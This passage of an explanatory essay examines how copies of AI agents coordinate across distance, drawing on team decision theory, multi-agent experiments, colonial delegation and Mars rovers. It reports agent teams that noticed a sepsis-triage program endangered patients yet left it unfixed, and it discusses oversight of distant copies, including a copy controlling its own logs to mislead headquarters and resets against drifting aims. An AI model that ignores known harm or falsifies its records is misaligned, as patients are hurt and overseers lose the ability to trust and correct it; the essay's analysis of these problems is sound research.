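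The puzzle is just as hard when the agents are identical, since a winning pair has to follow the same tiling anyway. But all of the difficulty is in planning the tiling. Once somebody has found a valid one, any number of copies can follow it without exchanging messages. A many-copies system could likewise do its hardest planning before the copies separate, at least for situations it can foresee. The theorem also concerns exact solutions to the worst cases, and a merely good plan may be much easier to find.

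Free communication removes the extra difficulty. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) showed that planning for a team is NEXP-complete without messages but PSPACE-complete with free messages, the same class as planning for one agent with partial information. With free messages, the agents can pool all their observations at every step and act as one.

Their model assumes that messages arrive instantly and without errors. If messages took *d* steps, the copies could still pool all but their last *d* observations, which would be private. With two possible observations per step, each copy would have 8 possible private histories at a delay of 3 steps and about a million at a delay of 20. As with the size of a single process, the important quantity is the delay relative to how fast the copies think.

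### Predicting a copy of yourself

Identical copies can predict each other's decisions by working out what they would do themselves, as the copy on Mars might do for the copy on Earth. The copies in the factory example rely on this. Copy 1 goes halfway to its ideal because it knows that copy 2 will go halfway to its own. At *k* = 1, the loss is 2 if each copy picks its own ideal, and knowing each other's rule lets them reduce it to 1. To reduce it further to 2/3, each copy would need to know what the other has seen, which it can't learn by examining itself.

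A copy can better guess the other's ideal if the two factories have similar conditions. Suppose the ideals are normally distributed with correlation ρ. Copy 1's best estimate of θ₂ is then ρθ₁. *Team Decision Problems with Convex Quadratic Constraints* (2015) restates Radner's result that the best rules in such a case are linear. With linear rules, the loss without messages is 2*k*(1 − ρ)/(1 + *k*(1 − ρ)). At *k* = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.18, against 0.07 with full sharing. So copies that see nearly the same things lose little by not exchanging messages.

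Similarity causes trouble when the copies need to do different things, like the two ambulance crews that drive to the same casualty. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that when 30 agents built on the same model came online at the same moment to write a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment it describes, agents with no other way to coordinate had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity. They all repeated their requests, up to 30 times a second, and in one run they made 2.4 million requests and had 117 jobs accepted.

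The same effect appeared in a traffic experiment. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports that a shared warning led the main population of language-model agents to keep avoiding the less crowded road, which slowed travel for the whole group. Of the 240 human participants, 129 had average travel times under 60 minutes, but no agent did. Agents from two other model families also tended to avoid the less crowded road, but to a lesser extent.

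A trivial difference between copies can fix this. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) put agents in groups of nine that could finish all eight of their jobs only if at least six requests went to option A and at least two to option B. Each agent saw a random number unrelated to the task, which was the same for all nine agents in one version and different for each in another. For one of the models, using different numbers hardly changed how many agents chose A overall (158 of 216, against 160 with the same number), but it mixed the choices within groups, and nine of the 24 groups finished every job. A designer could get a more reliable result by giving each copy a serial number and a rule for which jobs go with it.

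Copies also become worse at predicting each other as their histories diverge. Copy 1 needs copy 2's context to reproduce its reasoning exactly, but prediction was meant to make sending that context unnecessary. Without it, copy 1 has to guess both what copy 2 has seen and what copy 2 thinks copy 1 has seen, because copy 2's choice depends on both. If the copies keep learning, their weights change too, and then copy 1 couldn't work out how copy 2 will respond even from a complete record of copy 2's experience. Anthropic expects agents with different backgrounds to behave less alike than those in its experiments. Such agents would be less likely to all choose the same option, but they would also find each other harder to predict.

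### When a team beats one agent

Developers now run teams of AI agents routinely, so they can measure some of these drawbacks. Each agent is usually a separate instance, and the agents exchange messages or files. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a tool in which a lead Claude agent divides up a question and sends subagents to search different parts of it at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead running Claude Opus 4 with subagents running the smaller Sonnet 4 outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% in Anthropic's internal tests.

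The team also used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Anthropic's later guide, *Building multi-agent systems*, reports that a team usually uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on the same task. It also reports that some developers spent months building elaborate teams, then found that one agent with better instructions did equally well. It is therefore unclear how much of the 90.2% gain came from the team structure and how much from the extra computation.

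Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to separate the two. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and capped every design at the same total number of reasoning steps. In "independent" teams, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. "Centralized" teams had a lead agent, "decentralized" teams debated among themselves, and "hybrid" teams combined the two. The table shows average success rates.

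| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | about 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | about 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | about 56% (independent) |
| Computer administration | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | 27.8% (centralized) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | 44.4% (independent) |
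| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | 17.0% (independent) |

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the relative difference ranged from +80.8% to −70%. The financial tasks are easy to divide, since one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three steps. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all of them could already see, and used up its budget on messages. The financial tasks resemble a low *k*, and the Minecraft tasks a high *k*.

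Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. That threshold is a ratio of two estimates from a statistical model, and one of them is not distinguishable from zero, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. They also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2-fold and centralized teams 4.4-fold. Those figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, while the share of failed tasks rose only by a factor of about 1.1 to 1.3.

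Larger groups can work if the task suits them. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 software projects. With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code without communicating found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the group's finds were outside the areas assigned to the separate agents, and without those the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Still, the group developed specialists and built its own tools, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches.

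When the agents had to build one game together, growing the group from 10 to 80 reduced the share of their changes that made it into the finished program. Two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, avoided most conflicts by rarely working on the same files. Only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted, though all the games were bad. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that in another set of software tasks, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams.

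### Missing information

A team can fail because the agent that acts lacks a fact that another agent has. It can also fail because no agent treats the problem as its own, even if one of them has every relevant fact. The two failures look alike from outside but need different remedies.

Anthropic tested how well agents pool facts when they can talk freely. Groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. After discussion, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of cases, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Besides being able to talk, agents must therefore recognise which of their own facts matter and give such facts from others more weight than the apparent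 consensus. The large lead of Mythos 5 suggests that better models can learn to do this.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served a whole group of people, which the paper calls a coordinator, with teams in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios across four settings. The agents in a team served people with different requests, so the results reflect mild conflicts of interest as well as divided information, but some of the failures had little to do with the conflicts.

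In one setting, agents arranged a group meal or a shared booking, and one person had a special request. In 94–99% of completed cases, somebody had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But new messages waited in a queue while an agent worked, and the request had reached that agent's context before it placed the order in only 47–67% of cases. The agent met the request 56–68% of the time if it had seen it and 19–36% if it had not. This is the Mars problem on a small scale, except that the message is unread rather than late.

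In the same study's clinic task, teams often failed even when an agent had all the relevant facts. Agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving someone else's appointment. In half of the scenarios, the facts that made a case urgent arrived over several calls, sometimes through different agents. In those scenarios, teams running Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 70% of cases and the coordinator in 85%. In 80% of the cases the teams missed, some agent had all the facts by the end, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them when it last acted. Missing information was a bigger problem for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5, since one agent ever had all the facts in only 47% of its missed cases.

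Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages. On the episodes that both kinds of team completed, teams without messaging succeeded in 81% of cases and teams with it in 69.5%. The teams without messaging could still read and write shared patient notes, which seem to have been enough for coordination.

### Failures of responsibility

In psychology, "diffusion of responsibility" is the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same tendency in agents that shared a goal and ran on the same model.

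In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but these aims were incompatible. Of the 100 patients in the test, 28 had sepsis, so meeting the first aim meant treating at least 27 patients at $4,000 each. Discharging the rest at $500 each would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents had to decide which aim mattered more. In one condition a single agent did the whole job, and in the other a manager divided it among eight programmers who couldn't message each other.

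The team's programs identified a smaller share of sepsis patients than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. More capable models don't always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, is therefore weak evidence of how a team will behave.

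Across all five models, the single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than the team's. To find the cause, the researchers had a language model check the agents' records for whether any agent had tested the finished sepsis program, noticed that it endangered patients, and tried to fix it. The difference fell to 18 points after adjusting for whether any agent had tested the program, 17 after adjusting for whether any had noticed the harm, and 4 after adjusting for whether any had tried to fix it.

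More than half of the gap was thus associated with the final step, where agents knew about the harm but did nothing about it. The exact split depends on the order in which the researchers added the three behaviours to the analysis. The researchers also observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random, so the analysis can't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. For the news recommender, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

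The shared computing budget in *Worse Together* produced a similar failure. Between 4 and 16 researchers each had an agent with a queue of jobs, and the budget couldn't cover every job. Teams running Opus 5 achieved 30% of the best possible value, compared with 64% for the coordinator. As teams grew from 4 agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% to 25% with one OpenAI model and from 66% to 10% with Sonnet 5. Paliskara and colleagues think this probably happened because no agent took charge of deciding which jobs came first.

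### Which remedies worked

The remedies that worked matched the cause of the failure.

| Setting | Main problem | What helped | What didn't reliably help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis program | Nobody tested or repaired the whole | A safety lead plus a written safety specification | Peer review, group chat |
| Shared computing budget | Nobody ranked the jobs | A lead told to maximise total value | Messages alone |
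| Group orders | The agent ordered before reading its messages | A block on ordering until it had read them | A lead with sole power to order |
| Urgent appointments | Agents didn't act on what they knew | Firm instructions to book the patient | Direct messages |

For the sepsis program, Srinivasan and colleagues made one of the eight programmers responsible for the whole system's safety and let it change anyone's code. When the manager also set out the safety requirements in a document, every model's team came close to the single agent's level or exceeded it. The document seems to have worked differently from the safety lead. It made the agents' individual decisions more cautious, but didn't make them test more or notice more harm. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't work reliably, perhaps because it left open who should act.

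A lead also helped with the computing budget. Once the lead was told to maximise total value, teams with 4 or 8 users did better than the coordinator, although the largest teams still did not. With group orders, the lead made almost no difference. In reruns of episodes that Opus 5 teams had failed, 47.4% succeeded with a lead and 45.5% with no change. Giving one agent authority is not much use if it acts before the relevant facts reach it. A simple check that stopped an agent from ordering while it had unread messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

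The clinic's agents improved without a lead or more information when they were told to insist on a same-day visit, use facts from other callers and book before the call ended. These instructions raised Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3%, but it had no such instructions.

Future agents may not need this much help. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts, and predicts that this reliance won't last. Training could teach copies to look after the whole system and to speak up when they have a decisive fact. But it can't give the copy at one factory the information that the copy at the other has just observed. However well the two copies are trained, their expected loss at *k* = 1 stays at 1 until a message gets through.

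## Why distance forces local autonomy: armies, empires and spacecraft

The two factories do worse when messages are missing, even though their copies want exactly the same thing. Generals, colonial ministers and spacecraft engineers have faced a harder choice, because the people and machines they sent away did not always do what headquarters would have done. They could either send orders based on old news or let those on the spot decide and accept some decisions they disliked.

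### Old news or an unfaithful agent

In a simple model, headquarters wants a distant site to match a setting to local conditions, and its loss is the square of the error. Conditions drift at random, and the variance of the change grows by *s* each minute. Headquarters does best by ordering the site to match the conditions in its latest report. If that report is *T* minutes old when the order takes effect, the expected loss is *sT*.

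A local agent sees the conditions as they are, but its aim is off by *b*, either because it has ends of its own or because it has misunderstood its task. It loses *b*² however long the delay is. Headquarters should therefore delegate when

*b*² < *sT*, or *b* < √(*sT*).

The report has to reach headquarters and the order has to come back, so *T* is at least the round-trip time. The table shows the largest *b* worth tolerating when *s* = 1.

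| Link | Round trip | Largest tolerable *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth, by fibre | 0.2 seconds | 0.06 |
| Earth and Moon | 2.6 seconds | 0.2 |
| Earth and Mars at their closest | 6 minutes | 2.4 |
| Earth and Mars at their farthest | 44 minutes | 6.6 |

An agent with *b* = 4 loses 16, so headquarters should overrule it when Mars is close and leave it alone once the round trip exceeds 16 minutes. Longer delays justify tolerating less faithful agents, but the delay must quadruple to justify doubling *b*.

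The units are arbitrary, and the model leaves out a good deal. If headquarters knew *b* exactly and the agent followed instructions, headquarters could tell the agent to aim *b* lower, so *b* must be the error that remains after such corrections. Real conditions also tend to return to a usual level instead of drifting without limit. If their long-run variance is 25, a standing order to assume average conditions loses 25 however old the news is. No delay then justifies delegating to an agent with *b* above 5.

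### Delegation without delay

Economists call the party that gives orders the principal and the party that carries them out the agent. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, reached a similar condition for a principal who can ask a better-informed agent what is going on. An agent that wants a different outcome has a reason to distort its answers. Dessein showed that the principal does better to delegate the decision than to rely on those answers, as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. In the simple model, *b* represents the conflict and *sT* the uncertainty. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme.

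That result assumes that the principal knows how far the agent's aims differ from its own. In *Communication Breakdown*, Rush, Smirnov and Wait (2010) let this difference be uncertain and found cases in which the principal should ask the agent for advice but make the decision itself. Uncertainty may be the more realistic assumption for a copy long out of contact, since headquarters wouldn't know how much the copy had changed.

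A principal can also keep the right to decide and still have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, the principal learns which project is best with probability *p*, and the agent does so with probability *q*. The principal's best project is worth 1 to it, and the agent's favourite is worth α on average. If the principal is informed and has formal authority, it picks its own favourite. If it isn't informed, it approves whatever the agent proposes. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, the principal's expected payoff is

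*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*α if it keeps formal authority, and

*q*α + (1 − *q*)*p* if it delegates.

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and α = 0.8, keeping authority yields 0.52 and delegating yields 0.50. But an agent that nobody can overrule has more reason to investigate. If delegation raises *q* to 0.7, delegating yields 0.59 even if the principal becomes less attentive and *p* falls to 0.1. If the principal is so far away that news always arrives too late, *p* is zero and both arrangements yield *q*α, so the agent has real authority whatever its orders are.

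The benefit from greater initiative may not matter for copies of an AI model, which presumably don't need the promise of autonomy to motivate them, but late news affects them as much as it affects anyone.

Aghion and Tirole also describe contingent delegation, an intermediate arrangement very similar to one that empires used. The agent can start a project without approval. The principal can stop it later but loses something by doing so, and therefore stops it only when the damage from the project is greater than that loss.

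None of this covers the case where several distant sites must coordinate their decisions. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, by Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, shows that decentralising can be better even when coordination is extremely important. In their model, a greater need for coordination makes self-interested managers share more information with each other and less with headquarters. Copies that really share a goal have no such reason to mislead headquarters, so the team theory in the previous section fits them better.

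### Orders that age slowly

The Prussian army adopted delegation as a principle in the nineteenth century. Its forces had grown too large for one commander to watch, and Helmuth von Moltke, who ran the general staff from 1857 to 1888, thought that no plan was reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. His orders told commanders what to achieve and left most of the method to them. If an officer's orders no longer fitted the situation, he was supposed to do what his superior would have wanted if he had known about the change. This approach is called *Auftragstaktik* in German and mission command in English-speaking armies.

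In the model's terms, a commander using mission command sends the part of the plan that drifts slowly, which is its purpose. An order to hold a bridge may be wrong within the hour if the enemy crosses elsewhere, but an order to keep the enemy away from the supply column is likely to stay right for much longer, and the officer at the river can work out what it requires. If the purpose drifts a hundredth as fast as the details, a statement of purpose that is 100 minutes old is no more out of date than a detailed instruction that is one minute old.

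Moltke used the telegraph to bring separate armies together against Austria in 1866. But on the night before the decisive battle at Königgrätz, his order to the Second Army went by horseman and took about four hours. He told its commander to attack the Austrian flank, but he couldn't know what the flank would look like when the army got there.

The same habits could also wreck a plan. At Spicheren in 1870, a Prussian division commander attacked what he took for a French rearguard and found himself facing a whole corps. Neighbouring commanders marched towards the gunfire without waiting for orders, which saved the attack, but the Prussians lost more men than the French, and the battle upset Moltke's plan to trap the French army later. Each commander acted reasonably on what he could see from the front, which was only part of the campaign.

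Mission command's contribution to Prussia's victories is hard to judge, because Prussia also had much better rifles than Austria in 1866 and better artillery than France in 1870. The practice spread, and the US Army built a version of it into its doctrine in the 1980s. Senior commanders can now watch a single patrol on live video, which makes it tempting to direct the patrol themselves. If they do so routinely, the patrol's leader may be unused to making decisions when an enemy jams the link.

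### Governors, ambassadors and the telegraph

The telegraph is the closest historical equivalent to an experiment on the model, because it cut the delay enormously while the distances stayed the same. Headrick (2010) reports in *A Double-Edged Sword* that a letter between Britain and India took four to six months each way by sail until the 1830s, that steamships had cut this to four to six weeks by 1858, and that a submarine cable cut it to six hours in 1870. If only speed mattered, the largest tolerable *b* would have halved with the steamship and then shrunk about twelvefold with the cable, and governors would have lost most of their freedom.

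Before the telegraph, a letter from Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, took about a month to reach London, and the reply took another. The governor therefore acted first on most matters and reported afterwards, and the Secretary of State for the Colonies in London approved or disapproved in retrospect. Only a few decisions, such as declaring war, needed his prior consent. Telegrams could make the journey in about four hours, so London could in principle have started giving instructions in advance, but this mostly did not happen. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, compared the telegrams with letters and memos from the second half of the nineteenth century and concluded that the telegraph did not transform how the colony's government worked. Officials still sent more letters than telegrams, and they repeated in letters what they had already telegraphed.

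One of Fletcher's examples suggests why. In February 1890, the governor telegraphed "M Clark recommends his son." The Secretary of State could understand the message only if he had already read a fuller account by post. The telegraph had low latency but very little bandwidth. A decision could arrive in hours, but the reasons for it still took weeks, and a minister needed those reasons to overrule a governor sensibly.

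High prices limited how much people could send by telegraph. According to Headrick, a twenty-word message to India on the overland line that opened in 1865 cost nearly three pounds and took more than six days on average. Steury's (2004) review of *Under the Wire*, David Nickles's book about diplomats and the telegraph, describes a US consular official in Budapest who, under instructions to save money, sent his warning of war to Washington by letter in July 1914. It arrived two weeks later, the day before Austria declared war on Serbia.

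In his book, Nickles writes that ambassadors lost real freedom as the telegraph moved decisions to foreign ministries at home. Steury is less convinced and suggests that the constraints may have been "more apparent and annoying than real", since most governments still hesitated to ignore a senior diplomat's advice.

There is better evidence that the telegraph restrained agents from starting wars and seizing land. Since 1816, nearly one in four territorial gains by great powers has been inadvertent, meaning that people on the spot took the land without orders and the government then kept it. Such cases were significantly more common where the territory was not connected to the global telegraph network. Unconnected places also differed in other ways, so the telegraph may not explain the whole difference. The finding is compatible with Fletcher's, because a short message is enough to forbid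 an invasion but not to run a colony's schools.

South Africa had no direct cable to London when the Zulu War began in 1879, and did not get one until the end of that year. Hill's *The Agency Problem of Empire* describes how the governor of the Cape, Sir Bartle Frere, and his colleague Theophilus Shepstone sent London false reports that the Zulu were about to attack. The war cost Britain 4.9 million pounds, and both men were soon recalled to London in disgrace. Faster messages would have helped London to forbid the war, but they would not have made the reports true. The simple model leaves out this problem because it assumes that headquarters gets honest news late.

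Fast links could also make the centre too confident. Headrick notes that in the Crimean War of the 1850s, the telegraph let the British and French governments interfere actively in operations. A system that connects its distant parts more closely to the centre usually connects them to each other too. Rulers had paid for these links, but news that travelled over them later helped Indian nationalists in different regions unite against British rule.

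### Communication and knowledge in firms

Researchers have measured local autonomy more carefully in modern companies. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2014) studied about 1,000 manufacturing firms in the United States and seven European countries. They asked plant managers how much they could invest without approval from headquarters, and who really decided on hiring, new products and sales. They combined the answers into one autonomy score and compared it with the technology each firm used.

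In the theory behind the study, people handle the problems they know how to solve and pass the rest up. Better communication makes it easier to ask for help, so more decisions move up, while easier access to information lets people work out more answers themselves, which keeps decisions local. The study used intranets, the private networks that link a firm's sites, as a proxy for communication. Its proxy for access to information was enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, shared databases that show managers current orders, stock and accounts.

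Both predictions held. Plant managers had about 0.19 standard deviations more autonomy in firms with ERP and about 0.19 less in firms with intranets. The effects are modest. If either technology became 60% more common, a rise of about 20 percentage points, average autonomy would shift by only about 0.04 standard deviations. Production workers also had more autonomy where computer-aided design and manufacturing were used, but the effect of intranets on workers was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

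Firms choose their own technology, so these results are correlations. To get better evidence of causation, the researchers used each firm's distance from the German headquarters of SAP, the leading supplier of ERP. Nearby firms were more likely to adopt ERP, and the resulting estimate again linked ERP to more autonomy, though it was very imprecise. Neither effect was noticeably different when headquarters and plant were on the same site. The study therefore supports the idea that authority depends on how easily people can ask others and how easily they can find things out themselves, but it provides little evidence about distance itself.

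The simple model can include the second of these costs. If the local agent observes conditions with an error of variance *v*, its loss becomes *b*² + *v*, and delegation wins when *b*² + *v* < *sT*. Faster links reduce *T*, which favours central control, while better local knowledge reduces *v*, which favours delegation. Engineers could therefore speed up the links in a many-copies system and still end up delegating more decisions to the copies, if the copies' judgement improves faster.

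### What a rover decides

Two rovers on Mars show how much local ability matters. Curiosity, which landed in 2012, has done about 6% of its driving autonomously, and Perseverance, which landed in 2021, about 90%. Both are almost exactly the same distance from Earth, so the delay, *T*, can't account for the difference. Curiosity generally has to stop to photograph the ground and work out its next short stretch, which makes autonomous driving slow. Perseverance has a separate computer for processing images and can plan its path while moving.

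Mission staff on Earth still decide where Perseverance goes and which scientific targets to visit. For an ordinary drive, planners look at pictures and slope data and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart. The rover finds its own way between them, steers round rocks and stops if it meets something outside its safety limits. It can also choose some rocks to study with its instruments, using criteria that scientists have set.

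The arrangement saves a lot of waiting. On 10 December 2025, Perseverance drove 246 metres in two and a half hours. If it had needed approval from Earth every five metres, with a signal round trip of 25 minutes, it would have spent about 20 hours waiting. In practice the wait could be longer, because rover teams usually send one set of commands per Martian day. For most decisions, *T* is the length of the planning cycle, and light's travel time is a small part of that.

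That drive and another of 210 metres two days earlier were the first on another planet to follow routes planned by AI, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models examined pictures from orbit and a map of slopes, identified hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and laid out a continuous path with waypoints. Engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checked more than 500,000 variables and sent the plan to Mars.

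An AI on Earth planned the two drives using pictures that human planners would have used, and people checked the plans before sending them to the rover. The AI did the human planners' job, but the rover had about as much authority as on its other drives, so ScienceAlert's description of the drives as travel "without human control" is easy to misread. Moving the planner to Mars would be a much larger step, which JPL's managers have so far only talked about.

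Uncertainty about its own position also limited Perseverance. According to ScienceAlert, the rover's estimate of its position becomes less accurate as it drives, and people have corrected it by matching the rover's pictures to orbital maps, which requires a full exchange with Earth. At the time of the AI-planned drives, JPL was developing software to let the rover do the matching itself. In the model, this would keep *v* from growing during a long drive.

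Spacecraft must make some decisions without waiting for Earth. When Perseverance landed on Mars, its signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth and the descent took about seven, so it was on the ground before anyone at JPL could know that it had entered the atmosphere. On the way down, it compared its camera pictures with a stored map and chose a safe spot within the area that people had selected.

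When most spacecraft meet a situation their programmers did not foresee, they switch off what they don't need, point an antenna at Earth and wait for instructions. NASA's New Horizons did this ten days before it flew past Pluto in 2015, when a radio signal took about nine hours to make the round trip, and engineers had time to restore it. Waiting during the closest part of the flyby would have meant missing Pluto, so the team had programmed the spacecraft to restart and continue its observations if a problem occurred in those hours. Its designers had decided in advance when it should act without consulting Earth, based on how much a delay would harm the mission.

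### Keeping distant agents loyal

NASA can reduce *b* in a rover by fixing its software, but empires and trading companies had to work with people, who had interests of their own. Hill describes some of their methods. The Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in North America from 1670, worried that its agents would keep the best furs for themselves. It paid high salaries so that agents had more to lose if they were dismissed, searched cargoes and audited accounts. It also made agents swear oaths, which proved largely unreliable, and hired mostly from the Orkney Islands so that its employees shared a culture. The Royal African Company, a slave-trading company, relied more on bonds, in which third parties promised to pay up to ten times an agent's annual salary if he cheated.

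The Colonial Office could not use all of these methods on governors. Hill compared two that it could use: paying governors so well that they feared dismissal, and letting the territories keep whatever was left after costs. Hill concluded from salary records for 1864 to 1911, and from the spread of the telegraph, that the Office relied mainly on the second. Governments also moved officials on after a few years, before they became too attached to local interests, but this meant losing what the officials had learned. Disease forced something like rotation on the Royal African Company. Almost none of its agents renewed their contracts, and it never built a common culture among them.

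Doctrine should carry over to copies best. Armies spend years teaching officers to think alike so that a brief statement of purpose is enough, while copies of one model begin with the same training and can infer what the others mean from the start. Aghion and Tirole mention recruitment and training as ways for a principal to bring its agents' aims closer to its own. With copies, the designer does nearly all of that work once, before the first copy leaves.

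This also means that every copy repeats the original's mistakes. Suppose ten sites each miss their target by *b*, and what matters is the total. If their errors are independent, as those of ten different governors might partly be, the total is typically off by about 3*b*. If the ten are copies with the same flaw, it is off by 10*b*. Selection helps only before copying, when the designer can test candidate models against each other and reject the worse ones. After that, all the candidates are identical, so the designer can't choose a more trustworthy one, as an employer could by hiring Orkneymen.

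Audits could work much better for copies than they did for the trading companies. Headquarters could keep a complete record of what a copy saw and did, then run another copy on the same inputs to see whether it made the same choices. But the record has to cross the link, and headquarters has to be able to trust it. A copy that controlled its own logs could mislead its superiors as Frere did. Salaries and bonds look less promising, because a faithful copy doesn't need them and it is unclear what an unfaithful one would fear losing.

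Rotation has a counterpart in resets, which replace a copy before its aims have wandered too far. The simple model gives a rough idea of how long headquarters could wait. Suppose a copy starts out perfectly faithful, and its aim then wanders at random, adding variance *u* per minute. After *t* minutes, its expected loss is *ut*, so it remains a better judge than headquarters until

*t* = (*s*/*u*)*T*.

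If the aim of a copy on Mars drifts a hundredth as fast as local conditions change, the copy remains a better judge than headquarters for 10 hours when a signal's round trip takes 6 minutes, and for about three days when it takes 44 minutes. Headquarters can therefore leave more distant copies alone for longer, but by the time it corrects them, they will have drifted further from headquarters and from each other.

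## Merging what separate instances learn

Resets discard what distant copies have learned. The main proposal for keeping that knowledge is to periodically merge the copies and restart them all from the merged model. If merging lost nothing, a system could have both local autonomy and something close to a shared mind.

### A firm that reabsorbs its copies

In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a future Google run by "mega-Sundar", an AI counterpart of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Mega-Sundar constantly sends out specialised copies to write code, negotiate and answer customers, and then reabsorbs what they learn. The copies might send back written summaries or pass on their internal representations directly, or the system might edit particular insights into the central model's weights. Patel expects the firm to preserve and share all the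 tacit knowledge from millions of copies. He was only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

Every existing way of combining what copies learn loses something.

| Method | What each copy sends | When | What tends to get lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated averaging | Its weights, or the change in them | Every few dozen to few thousand training steps | Rare changes, and changes that cancel out |
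| Task-vector merging | The change in its weights | Usually once, after training | Changes that conflict with other copies' changes |
| Distillation | Its answers to chosen inputs | Whenever the central model trains | Anything those inputs don't bring out |
| Training on experience | Records of what it did, with scores | Continuously or in batches | Anything the records and scores leave out |
| Shared written memory | Notes | At any time | Skills that are hard to put into words |

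### Averaging the weights

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, wanted phones to train a shared model without uploading their users' data. Their method, federated averaging, works in rounds. A server sends the current weights to some of the phones. Each phone trains the model on its own data for a while and sends back the result. If phone *k* has *n*ₖ examples and returns weights *w*ₖ, and the participating phones have *n* examples in total, the new shared model is

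*w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ.

A phone with three times as much data therefore has three times as much influence.

The phones have to communicate much less often if they do more work in each round. In a simulation with public posts from more than 500,000 social network users, the model reached a target accuracy at predicting the next word in 35 rounds, compared with 820 when each phone took only one step per round. Averaging was less effective when the phones had very different data. In a test with handwritten digits, averaging cut the number of rounds by a factor of up to 35 if every phone had a random mix, but by a factor of less than 3 if most phones had only two of the ten digits. With some settings, it needed more rounds than the one-step method.

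Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted this approach to language models. Each of *k* workers, which could be whole data centres, starts from shared weights θ and takes *H* training steps on its own data. It then sends the total change in its weights, Δᵢ = θᵢ − θ. In its simplest form, the update to the shared model is

θ(new) = θ + η (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ)/*k*,

where η sets the size of the step. DiLoCo also adds momentum, which carries part of earlier updates forward, so the shared model moves further in directions that persist from one round to the next.

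The main experiment used eight workers and merged them every 500 steps. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better). Standard training with the same computation reached 15.30, although it communicated 500 times as often. A single model that took eight times as many steps, one after another, reached 14.72. The eight merged copies therefore learned less than a single model trained on the same amount of data, but they needed only an eighth of the time.

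Averaging also dilutes anything that only one copy has learned. If one copy in a thousand learns to recognise a rare fault and the others learn nothing that affects the same weights, the average contains a thousandth of that copy's change. Adding the changes instead would preserve the rare one, but if every copy had made the same change, adding would apply it a thousand times. Neither rule comes close to the perfect preservation that Patel describes.

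### When changes conflict

Researchers also merge models that have trained for different tasks, usually only once, after training has finished. The change that training for task *i* makes to a common starting model θ₀ is called a task vector, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀. The merged model is

θ₀ + λ (τ₁ + τ₂ + …),

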